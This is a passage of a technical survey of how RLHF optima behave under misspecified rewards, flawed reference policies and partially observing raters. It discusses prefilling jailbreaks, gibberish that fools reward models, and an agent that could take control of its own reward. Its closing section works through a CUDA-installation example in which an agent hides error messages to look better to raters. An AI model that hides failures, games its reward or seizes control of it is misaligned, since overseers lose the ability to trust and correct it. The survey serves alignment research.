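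Qi and colleagues give a reason why training might still never get that far. In reinforcement learning, the model earns rewards only on answers it writes itself, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening. In the example where breaking off earns 0.5, a policy might write the harmful opening once in a million answers and then continue like the reference policy. At β = 0.5, failing to recover would lower its score by less than a millionth of a unit of reward. This policy is very nearly optimal, but prefilling would defeat it 95% of the time.

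Two other papers attribute this to gradients. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue that later tokens receive a weaker training signal because they influence fewer subsequent predictions. On a Llama 3.1 model, they measured a KL divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at late ones. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that the gradient is small once an answer is under way because the untrained model predicts the next token with high probability.

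Lyu and colleagues' theorem needs that probability to be close to 1, but they measured probabilities around 0.5, where their bound on the gradient is too loose to rule anything out. They present the measurements as support for a weaker version of the assumption, which is reasonable, but the weaker version would imply only that the late gradients are smaller, not that they are negligible. Their account also overlaps with the explanation from the objective. When a model learns to imitate refusals, the later tokens of a refusal have small gradients partly because the model already predicts them well.

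The decline in KL divergence along the answer fits all of these accounts. Four other findings help to tell them apart:

- **Training on recoveries.** Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples that start with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests. The success rate of five-token prefilling fell from 42% to 2.8%, and that of forty-token prefilling from 57% to 4.5%. This supports the explanation from the objective and the data, because ordinary gradient descent taught the model to recover deep into an answer as soon as the data asked for it. It doesn't show whether the original reward was indifferent to recovery or the original training simply never sampled a chance to recover.
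- **Amplifying a small difference.** Bach and colleagues took a safety-trained model and, while it was writing, penalised the tokens that the untrained model favoured more. Prefilling success fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. If training had left the later positions exactly where they started, there would have been no difference to amplify, so this favours incomplete learning. But the prefilled text was only four tokens long, and much of the effect may come from positions near the start.
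- **Recognising harm.** *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examined the model's internal state there. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to separate the further the answer had gone. So the models don't continue because they fail to recognise harm, but this is compatible with either an indifferent objective or incomplete training.
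- **Changing the order of the examples.** Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They began with models stripped of their safety training and varied how the training presented the pairs. The table gives the success rates of prefilling.

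| Training method | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 41.6% | 60.0% | 34.2% |
| Easy to hard | 36.3% | 59.3% | 26.8% |
| Growing pool, easy pairs first | 35.4% | 44.6% | 19.6% |
| Growing pool in three stages, with a new reference policy at each | 29.1% | 23.5% | 15.3% |

The first two methods have the same loss, data and reference policy, so they have the same exact optimum. Any difference between them must come from the training path. That difference is modest for two of the models and well within the variation between runs for Qwen3. The growing pool helps more, but it also shows the model the easy pairs more often, so the comparison is less clean. The staged method has the largest effect, including about 2.7 times as much suppression of harmful tokens at positions 20 to 100. It also changes the objective, because the KL penalty in each stage is relative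 to the policy from the previous stage.

On this evidence, both the objective and the training path contribute to the problem. The largest improvements came from changing what the model is trained on or the policy it is penalised for leaving, which suggests that longer training on the usual objective would leave much of the problem unsolved.

Young proposes adding a penalty for failing to recover. Training gives the policy the opening of a harmful answer and applies a penalty of weight $\mu$ whenever the policy's next token doesn't signal a retreat, as "Sorry" does. If the penalty is equally strong at every position, the exact optimum for this objective multiplies the odds of such a token by $e^{\mu}$ beyond the harm horizon. With $\mu$ = 5, a 1% chance of recovery becomes 60%. So if the untrained model always has at least a 1% chance, the trained policy has at least a 60% chance after any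 opening of the kind used in training, however long. This qualifies the 2023 result on prompts, where a longer context was always more dangerous. But a policy can write "Sorry" and then continue the harmful answer, and Young acknowledges that a real network may be unable to represent the solution.

A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so training the first tokens also changes the later ones. Young predicts that these side effects won't make recovery more likely, and proposes measuring recovery directly to test this. The supporting proof shows that changes beyond the horizon are uncorrelated with harm. But harm is already fixed there, so this would be true of any change, including one that made the model recover every time. The proof therefore doesn't support the prediction, which has to be tested by the measurement.

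### Adding a hard safety constraint

A developer who doesn't want harm to be merely rare can make safety a constraint. *Safe RLHF* (2023) separates the reward $r$, for helpfulness, from a cost $c$, for harm. The policy then maximises the usual objective subject to a limit $b$ on its expected cost. For a suitable multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, the exact solution is again a tilted policy:

$$\pi_\lambda(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y) - \lambda\, c(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

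*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) shows that finding $\lambda$ is a convex problem with an explicit formula for the function to minimise. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), when there is a single constraint, the slope of that function is the budget minus the policy's expected cost. So one raises $\lambda$ while the policy is over budget and lowers it while the policy is under budget.

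Suppose that in the three-answer example the harmful answer is just as useful to the user as the helpful one, so that the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 1. The harmful answer has a cost of 1 and the others have a cost of 0. At β = 0.5, the optimum without a constraint gives the harmful answer 1.3% of the time. Limiting the expected cost to 0.001 requires a $\lambda$ of about 1.3, and the policy then gives the harmful answer 0.1% of the time. This is as often as the limit allows, because reducing harm further would lower the policy's score.

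The limit applies to the average cost over all prompts, so safe answers to some prompts can offset unsafe answers to others. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Costs in these methods can be negative, and an answer counts as unsafe if its cost is above zero. If a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5 and the model meets the limit, although the second answer is unsafe. In one experiment, they started with a model that met the average limit even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under that limit did not make it safer.

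Their remedy is to replace each cost with max(c, 0), so that very safe answers earn no credit. This is equivalent to requiring every answer to be safe, but only if $\lambda$ can grow without limit. At any finite $\lambda$, the formula still gives unsafe answers some probability. If the constraint holds exactly, the optimum is the reward-tilted policy with the unsafe answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled, assuming that the reference policy gives safe answers some probability. Removing the unsafe answers lowers the best score by $-\beta \ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the unconstrained optimum gives an unsafe answer. In the example, the reduction is only 0.007.

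The constraint is hard to enforce. Peng and colleagues call it notoriously challenging to find a policy that is safe on every answer, because the space of answers is vast and the cost function has no explicit form. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) requires safety only in expectation, arguing that a constraint on every answer would make training brittle. Even the average constraint may fail in practice. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that the problem is no longer concave once the policy is a neural network, so training alternates between approximate updates of the policy and of $\lambda$. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), *Safe RLHF* offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. The 2025 paper proposes a method that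 would meet the limit with a chosen level of confidence.

A constraint doesn't automatically help with partly written answers either. If every continuation of a harmful opening has the same cost, the cost cancels out of $\pi_\lambda(v \mid u)$, just as a constant reward did, but the reward for helpfulness remains. The constrained optimum then favours the most useful continuation, which may be more dangerous than what the reference policy would have written. If the constraint reduces the opening's probability to zero, the objective doesn't restrict what the policy does when a user supplies that opening.

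## What happens at the optimum when the reward or the reference policy is flawed?

A single wrong score can turn the exact optimum from a very safe policy into a very harmful one. In the three-answer example, suppose the reward model mistakenly gives the harmful answer a score of 2 instead of −1 and scores the other two correctly. The table shows the proxy reward, which training maximises, next to the true utility, which still counts the harmful answer as −1.

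| | Harmful answer | Proxy reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 0.815 | 0.785 |
| Optimum at β = 5 | 1.3% | 0.830 | 0.792 |
| Optimum at β = 1.3 | 2.4% | 0.875 | 0.802 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 9.0% | 1.003 | 0.731 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.997 | −0.995 |

Mild optimisation still raises true utility in this example, but strong optimisation lowers it drastically. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) gives a formula that explains why. The change in true utility equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between the utility and the tilting factor exp(proxy reward/β)/Z. When β is large, this is roughly the covariance of the utility and the proxy reward, divided by β. That covariance is 0.038 here. It is positive because the two scores agree on the helpful and bland answers, which make up 99% of the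 reference policy's output. As β shrinks, the exponential gives the rare harmful answer more weight, and below about β = 0.7 the optimum is worse than the reference policy.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example, in which the least acceptable answer has a probability of 2% and the highest reward. There too, the reward correlates positively with acceptability under the starting policy.

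Write $r$ for the correct reward, $\tilde r$ for the proxy and $\pi^*$ for the optimum under the correct reward. The optimum under the proxy is then

$$\tilde\pi(y) \propto \pi^*(y)\, e^{(\tilde r(y) - r(y))/\beta}.$$

If the reward overrates a harmful answer, the error multiplies that answer's odds at the optimum by exp(error/β). An error of 3 multiplies the odds by about 400 at β = 0.5 and by about 10 trillion at β = 0.1. Lowering β therefore makes the harmful answer more likely, whereas it made the optimum safer when the reward was correct. The formula holds whatever the source of the error, including mistakes by human raters.

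### A reward model can test well and still have a bad optimum

The faulty reward model in the example would look good in testing. If we draw pairs of different answers from the reference policy, the model ranks 96% of them correctly. Its average error is only 0.03, because the error of 3 affects one answer in a hundred.

The optimum can be unsafe even when the average error is far smaller than this. Suppose the reference policy gives a bad answer with probability $p$. The bad answer has a utility of −1, and all other answers have a utility and a reward of 0. The optimum gives the bad answer half the time if the reward model scores it at about $\beta \ln(1/p)$. If $p$ is one in a million and $\beta$ is 0.1, that score is only 1.4. The average error is then about 2.4 millionths, and a developer who tested 100,000 answers sampled from the reference policy would have roughly a 10% chance of seeing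 the bad one.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove an upper bound on the utility lost by optimising a proxy when the proxy and true rewards are both bounded. The loss is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the true reward times the proxy's root-mean-square error, both measured under the reference policy. The constant depends on β, and in the one-in-a-million example it would have to be at least 200,000, so a developer would learn little from the bound without an extraordinarily accurate reward model.

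Monteiro Paes and colleagues also argue that the usual training of reward models does not control this error. Reward models learn from comparisons that show which answer people preferred but not by how much, so a learned reward can fit the comparisons perfectly and still be far from the true reward. Only errors that raise some answers relative to others affect the optimum. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, says that one of the most important open problems is to find the conditions under which optimising a proxy stays safe.

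### Light and heavy tails

Unlike in the cases so far, disaster does not always require a small β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that with some reward errors, a policy can stay extremely close to the reference policy and earn an enormous proxy reward without any gain in utility. The paper calls this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

It depends on how quickly very high rewards become rare. Draw an answer from the reference policy and let $U$ be its proxy reward. The distribution of $U$ is heavy-tailed if

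$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(U > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0,$$

which means that the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential. Power laws are heavy-tailed and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

Suppose that the proxy reward exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$, for $x$ of at least 1. Its mean under the reference policy is 1.5. Rewards above a million occur once in $10^{18}$ answers. Now take a policy that gives answers from this extreme group once in 10,000 times and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its average proxy reward is about 150 higher, yet its KL divergence from the reference is only

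$$10^{-4} \ln \frac{10^{-4}}{10^{-18}} \approx 0.003 \text{ nats.}$$

Answers further into the tail achieve the same gain with even less KL divergence. If the policy gives answers with rewards above a billion once in 10 million times, the divergence is about 0.000005 nats. This is because the required frequency is inversely proportional to the reward, while the divergence added each time the policy gives such an answer grows only with the logarithm of the answer's rarity under the reference policy.

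Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues generalises this to any heavy-tailed distribution. There is always another distribution with an arbitrarily large mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. Theorem 3 extends the result to a language model that writes one token at a time and receives a reward for the finished text. If the tails are light, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in the mean (Theorem 2). With a normally distributed reward, for instance, a KL divergence of 0.003 nats allows the mean to rise by at most 0.08 standard deviations.

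Catastrophic Goodhart combines these results to show that if the true utility is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, there are policies whose proxy reward goes to infinity while their KL divergence from the reference policy goes to zero. Their utility can therefore end up no higher than the reference policy's. The errors need not be independent of the utility.

Heavy tails cause an even more basic problem for an argument from the exact optimum, because no such optimum exists. The normalising constant $Z$ is the average of $e^{U/\beta}$ under the reference policy, which is infinite at every β when $U$ is heavy-tailed, so the objective has no upper limit. The policy that training produces then depends on the training process. Kwa and colleagues think the KL divergence is more likely to grow without limit, along with the proxy reward, than to shrink to zero, and utility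 might then grow too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed level. Once the proxy reward is large, making the policy's rare exploits more extreme raises that reward more than improving its ordinary answers does.

Theorem 4 gives the favourable case. If the proxy is the utility $V$ plus an error $X$, both are light-tailed, $V$ has no upper limit, and the two are independent under the reference policy, then the optimum's expected utility goes to infinity as β goes to zero. Independence does most of the work. Since $e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\, e^{X/\beta}$, tilting reweights the utility and the error separately, and the utility ends up with exactly the distribution it would have had without any error. The error only wastes part of the KL budget. If both parts are normal with a standard deviation of 1, spending 10 nats raises the utility by 3.2 instead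 of 4.5. (The theorem also needs tails thin enough for $Z$ to be finite at every β. Exponential tails count as light, but they make $Z$ infinite once β is small.)

In the three-answer example, the errors are not independent of the utility, since the only error is on the worst answer. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate independence, and that natural ways to weaken the assumption fail. In one of their examples, the utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero at every level of utility, but it varies only for answers with a utility between −1 and 1. The highest proxy rewards then come from lucky errors on ordinary answers, and the optimum's utility levels off at 1 however small β becomes. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but tilting favours the top of the range.)

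### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

A model with a maximum answer length has finitely many possible answers, so its reward has a highest possible value and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Heavy tails can still matter in practice if the rewards look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by a Llama 7B chat model. The Pythia model's scores for random text and Starling's scores for the Llama texts both looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. The Llama texts are the more relevant sample because training starts from a policy whose outputs are much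 closer to them than to random tokens.

Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored only a few points above ordinary text and was very improbable, with a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. Using it in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. By the tilting formula, the exact optimum would give this sequence a noticeable probability only if β were below about 0.002.

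The samples and the search therefore both suggest light tails. But light-tailed rewards don't strictly imply light-tailed errors, and Kwa and colleagues caution that a stronger search might find worse cases. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) later found such cases in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They trained a model to find meaningless text that a top-ranked reward model would score highly. Two versions of the method reached average scores of 33.64 and 43.78, while GPT-5's answers averaged 17.48 and random tokens scored below zero.

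That search had no KL penalty, so it doesn't show what a penalised optimum would do. If the reference policy's answers scored about as well as GPT-5's, the gibberish would have an advantage of 26 points. At β = 0.1, the optimum would give a particular piece of gibberish substantial probability only if its log-probability under the reference policy were above about −260. For a text of 2,048 tokens, that is an average of about −0.13 nats per token, which only extremely predictable text would reach. The penalty may therefore keep the optimum away from such text, even though the reward model favours it.

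Light tails don't guarantee good results either. Kwa and colleagues cite an earlier study by Gao and colleagues in which true reward fell under strong optimisation of small reward models. Independent, light-tailed errors would not produce that decline, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and utility are linked.

### Limiting what one error can do

An upper limit on the reward guarantees that an exact optimum exists, but how much safety it adds depends on the limit. In the three-answer example, the faulty rewards were already bounded by 2. If the developer capped every reward at 1 (the score the helpful answer deserves), the harmful answer's reward could at most equal the helpful one's. The harmful answer's probability would then be 1.3% at β = 0.5 and 1.6% at β = 0.1, instead of 9% and 99.7%. But a cap can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading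 agent whose real profits are heavy-tailed. With capped rewards, it would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Another option is to change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

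which approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. Raising the probability ratio to a power makes it very expensive to turn an extremely rare answer into an occasional one. The policy that gained 150 points of proxy reward for 0.003 nats of KL divergence has a Rényi divergence of order 2 of about 23 nats. With a Rényi budget of 0.003 instead, no policy could gain more than about 0.05, because at order 2 the gain is at most the reward's standard deviation times $\sqrt{e^{D_2} - 1}$.

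The exact solution also has a different form. If the budget is too small for the policy to give only top-scoring answers, the optimum is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \max(r(y) - t,\, 0)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

where the threshold $t$ depends on the budget. At α = 2, the multiplier grows in proportion to the reward above the threshold instead of exponentially. Answers below the threshold get a probability of exactly zero, which never happens under a KL penalty with finite rewards.

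A Rényi penalty limits how much proxy reward a policy can gain, but it doesn't correct a wrong ranking. In the three-answer example, with a budget of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, the optimal policy can give the mis-scored harmful answer every time.

In experiments with a small Qwen model, Zhang and colleagues made the proxy reward heavy-tailed by raising it to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as training moved the policy away from its starting point. Under Rényi penalties, it rose and levelled off. The same contrast appeared when the policy learned to exploit a reward model by using meaningless tokens. Both results favour the Rényi penalties, but the comparison isn't quite even because those penalties were also stronger. The experiments used the same β for every order, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never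 smaller than the KL divergence.

A quantiliser restricts the probability ratio directly. A $q$-quantiliser ranks the reference policy's answers by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. It is the exact optimum for expected proxy reward when no answer may be more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the reference policy. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates it with the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

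The safety guarantee follows from that limit. Let $c(y)$ be any cost that is never negative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y)\, c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, c(y),$$

so the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the reference policy's. The proxy reward doesn't appear in the bound, which therefore holds even if the proxy is badly wrong. With the faulty reward and $q$ = 0.1, the top tenth consists of the harmful answer and enough of the helpful one to make up the rest. The quantiliser gives the harmful answer 10% of the time, exactly ten times as often as the reference policy. Best-of-ten sampling, which has the same limit, gives it 9.6% of the time.

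The guarantee applies to whatever the quantiliser treats as one choice. If it makes ten decisions separately at $q$ = 0.1, it can make a particular sequence of ten up to 10 billion times as likely as under the reference policy. The reference policy must also be safe enough that $1/q$ times its harm is tolerable. According to the post *when to use quantilization*, the idea is that a teacher may leave some failures out of the reward, but not the mistakes the teacher often makes.

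A developer can also try to detect which rewards are unreliable. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. On a scale from 1 to 20, the models' scores for a typical answer had a standard deviation of about 2. The models agreed more closely on the difference between two answers' scores, especially for reasoning questions. In a simulated choice between three options with noisy reward estimates, policies that ignored the uncertainty did worse than the starting policy 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for policies that took it into account.

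Averaging several reward models helps if their errors differ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gap in utility between the resulting optimum and the correct one shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ models, assuming the models are right on average. If ten models all overrate the same harmful answer by 3, the average does too, and comparing their scores won't reveal the error. A pessimistic reward model guards against some shared errors by giving low scores to unfamiliar answers. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on such a reward did better without a KL penalty than with one, while policies trained on an ordinary reward still needed the penalty.

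### When the reference policy is an imitation

Quantilisers and KL penalties both rely on a trustworthy reference policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to choosing at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten one, and asks where trusted distributions come from. For language models, they come largely from imitating human writing. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to an imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates.

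The problem comes from the direction of the KL divergence. Training an imitator makes KL(person‖imitator) small, which severely penalises giving almost no probability to something the person does, but hardly penalises giving a little probability to something the person never does. If the person never takes a certain action and the imitator takes it once in 1,000 times, KL(person‖imitator) is only 0.001 nats. Yet a policy that copies the imitator exactly, and so has zero divergence from it, has an infinite divergence from the person. Cohen and colleagues state the general result in their Proposition 1: two policies can both be arbitrarily close to the imitator and infinitely far from each other.

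Optimisation can amplify the difference between the reference policy and the person it imitates. If the proxy reward for the forbidden action is 1 higher than for any other action, then at β = 0.1 the optimum raises that action's probability from 0.1% to about 96%. If the reference policy had matched the person exactly, the probability would have stayed at zero for every β.

Theorem 1 shows why more training data may not solve this, though it might seem to teach the imitator that people don't take the action. The theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives shorter programs more initial weight. The imitator updates its weights as it observes the actions of trusted people, then serves as the reference policy for an agent that maximises an imperfect utility function.

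For any event that has never happened before, each hypothesis about human behaviour has a counterpart that makes the same predictions until the event occurs, and then predicts a switch to near-optimal pursuit of the agent's utility function. The counterpart is a longer program, by $\Delta$ bits, because it needs code to recognise the event, compute the utility function and search for a good policy. Its initial weight is therefore smaller by a factor of at most $2^{\Delta}$. No amount of data from before the event can separate the two hypotheses. When the event happens, the imitator still gives at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of its weight to the switch, so the agent can follow the near-optimal policy with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about $\Delta \ln 2$ nats.

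That penalty applies only once, however long the agent keeps going. This also limits what a penalty can achieve at the exact optimum. If the utility lies between 0 and 1 and the near-optimal policy achieves $v$, the penalised optimum achieves at least $v - \beta \Delta \ln 2$. With $\Delta$ = 200 and β = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.14. Near-maximal utility is dangerous when the utility function is wrong. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could maximise its reward by taking control of how people award it.

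As the data grows, simple events stop being unprecedented, so the agent would have to wait for more complex ones, which take more code to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest still-unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the safe KL budget also grows extremely slowly.

Nobody can run the ideal imitator, because it considers every possible program. Its relevance depends on whether real language models are similarly slow to rule out simple behaviour. Cohen and colleagues tested this with Mixtral, an open language model, in a simulated conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and served as the reference policy for the teacher. The teacher earned reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and its total KL budget was 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

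The teacher learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, so a long exchange of empty messages earned a high total. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few messages, because after those Mixtral predicted that the empty messages would continue. With 20 nats, the teacher also switched to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's transcripts above the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time, and above the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

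When conversations were longer but the total KL budget stayed the same, empty messages were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence, not the average per token.

Cohen and colleagues also note that $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, and doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the policy was closer to Mixtral than to the people Mixtral imitates. Their doubt is plausible, but they didn't measure how often such conversations occur, and text from the web may well contain blank or broken transcripts. The experiment supports the claim that a small KL divergence is enough for an optimiser to push an imitator into a simple pattern, but it doesn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple.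 Silence probably did earn the most reward here, but they point out that this isn't what made it simple.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an imitator that keeps a set of hypotheses still plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one hypothesis gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.6, 0.38 and 0.02. The imitator uses 0.6, 0.3 and 0. These sum to 0.9, and with the remaining probability of 0.1 it asks a person what to do instead of guessing.

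If the true description of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any policy's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. The imitator gives probability zero to anything the person would never do, and so does the optimum. The true description stays in the set with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if the plausibility threshold is below $\delta$ times that description's initial weight. The sum over all time of the cube of the probability of asking for help is finite, so requests for help eventually become rare.

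*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies similar caution to predictions of harm. It gives an upper bound on the true probability of harm that holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$. To calculate the bound, each theory's predicted probability of harm is multiplied by the theory's current weight. The largest of these products is then divided by $\delta$ times the true theory's initial weight. The bound can be very conservative. If $\delta$ is 0.01 and the true theory's initial weight is 0.001, keeping the bound below 1% requires every theory's product to be below one in 10 million.

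The imitator that asks for help can't be computed exactly either, and Cohen and colleagues call it an open question how to approximate it. They suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step toward an approximation, but are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the hypotheses that matter.

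## What does the optimum look like when human raters misjudge or disagree?

When raters see only part of what a system did, the exact optimum is the policy whose work looks best to them, even if another policy does better work. When raters disagree, the optimum favours answers that win many comparisons, even if a minority would gain far more from a different answer. In both cases the reward model can fit the feedback perfectly, so more feedback of the same kind would not fix the problem, although it might reduce random errors in the reward.

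Most reward models assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which a rater prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(u(y) - u(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

where $u$ is the rater's utility. A rater picks an answer that is better by 1 about 73% of the time, and one that is better by 5 about 99.3% of the time. If all raters share one utility function and see everything, the log-odds of their choices equal the differences in utility. Unlimited comparisons then reveal the correct reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect the reward-tilted policy.

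### Raters who see part of the record

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop the assumption that raters see everything. Let $s$ be the full record of what an agent did and $G(s)$ its true return, the total reward that the run deserves. The rater sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$ about which record lies behind it. The rater then compares runs by their expected return under that belief:

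$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

A reward model that reads full records and fits these comparisons perfectly learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$. If $J(\pi)$ is the average of $G$ under a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ is the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, then training on the learned reward maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$.

The rater overestimates a run by $E^+ = \max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$ or underestimates it by $E^- = \max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. With bars for averages over a policy's runs, Lang and colleagues define two failures of a policy $\pi$ relative to a comparison policy $\pi_0$:

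- Deceptive inflation means that $\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi_0)$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_0)$. Raters overestimate $\pi$ by more, and it looks better to them.
- Overjustification means that $\bar E^-(\pi) < \bar E^-(\pi_0)$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi_0)$. Raters underestimate $\pi$ by less, but it does worse work. The paper's illustration is a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving what last week's work achieved, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

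Their Theorem 4.5 assumes that a given record always produces the same observation. If $\pi_{\text{true}}$ maximises $J$ but not $J_{\text{obs}}$, and $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not $J$, then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi_{\text{true}}$.

The proof starts from the fact that $E^+ - E^- = G_{\text{obs}} - G$ on every run, since at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over runs gives

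$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

$\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than $\pi_{\text{true}}$, so the right-hand side is larger for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$. The left-hand side must therefore be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation together with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with the lower $J$ is overjustification. The theorem covers plain reward maximisation, but the same steps work with a KL penalty if one subtracts the penalty from $J$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ throughout, including in the definitions.

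### An agent that can hide its errors

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. The drivers are worth 1. Installing CUDA adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages during the CUDA installation, but then a failure subtracts 6 because the user dislikes hidden failures. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. When the rater sees that log, they believe with probability $q$ that the agent hid a failure.

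The table compares the agent's options in two settings. In the first, the installation succeeds half the time and $q$ is 0.5. In the second, it succeeds 10% of the time and $q$ is 0.9.

| After the drivers | $J$, first setting | $J_{\text{obs}}$, first setting | $J$, second setting | $J_{\text{obs}}$, second setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Install with normal logging | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
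| Install with errors hidden | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first setting, the agent should install with normal logging, but hiding errors looks better to the rater. A visible failure has a return of −4, whereas the rater values the ambiguous log at −2, halfway between the return of 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. This is deceptive inflation, and the rater overestimates the return by 1.5 on average. With a KL penalty of β = 0.5 and a reference policy that chooses each option equally often, the optimal policy hides errors 88% of the time, compared with 27% if it were trained on the correct return.

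In the first setting, hiding errors beats normal logging for every $q$ below 5/6, so a more suspicious rater would remove the incentive to hide them. In the second setting, suspicion causes overjustification. The agent should stop, but stopping looks to the rater like a hidden failure. To show that it is hiding nothing, the agent under the optimal policy attempts an installation that will probably fail.

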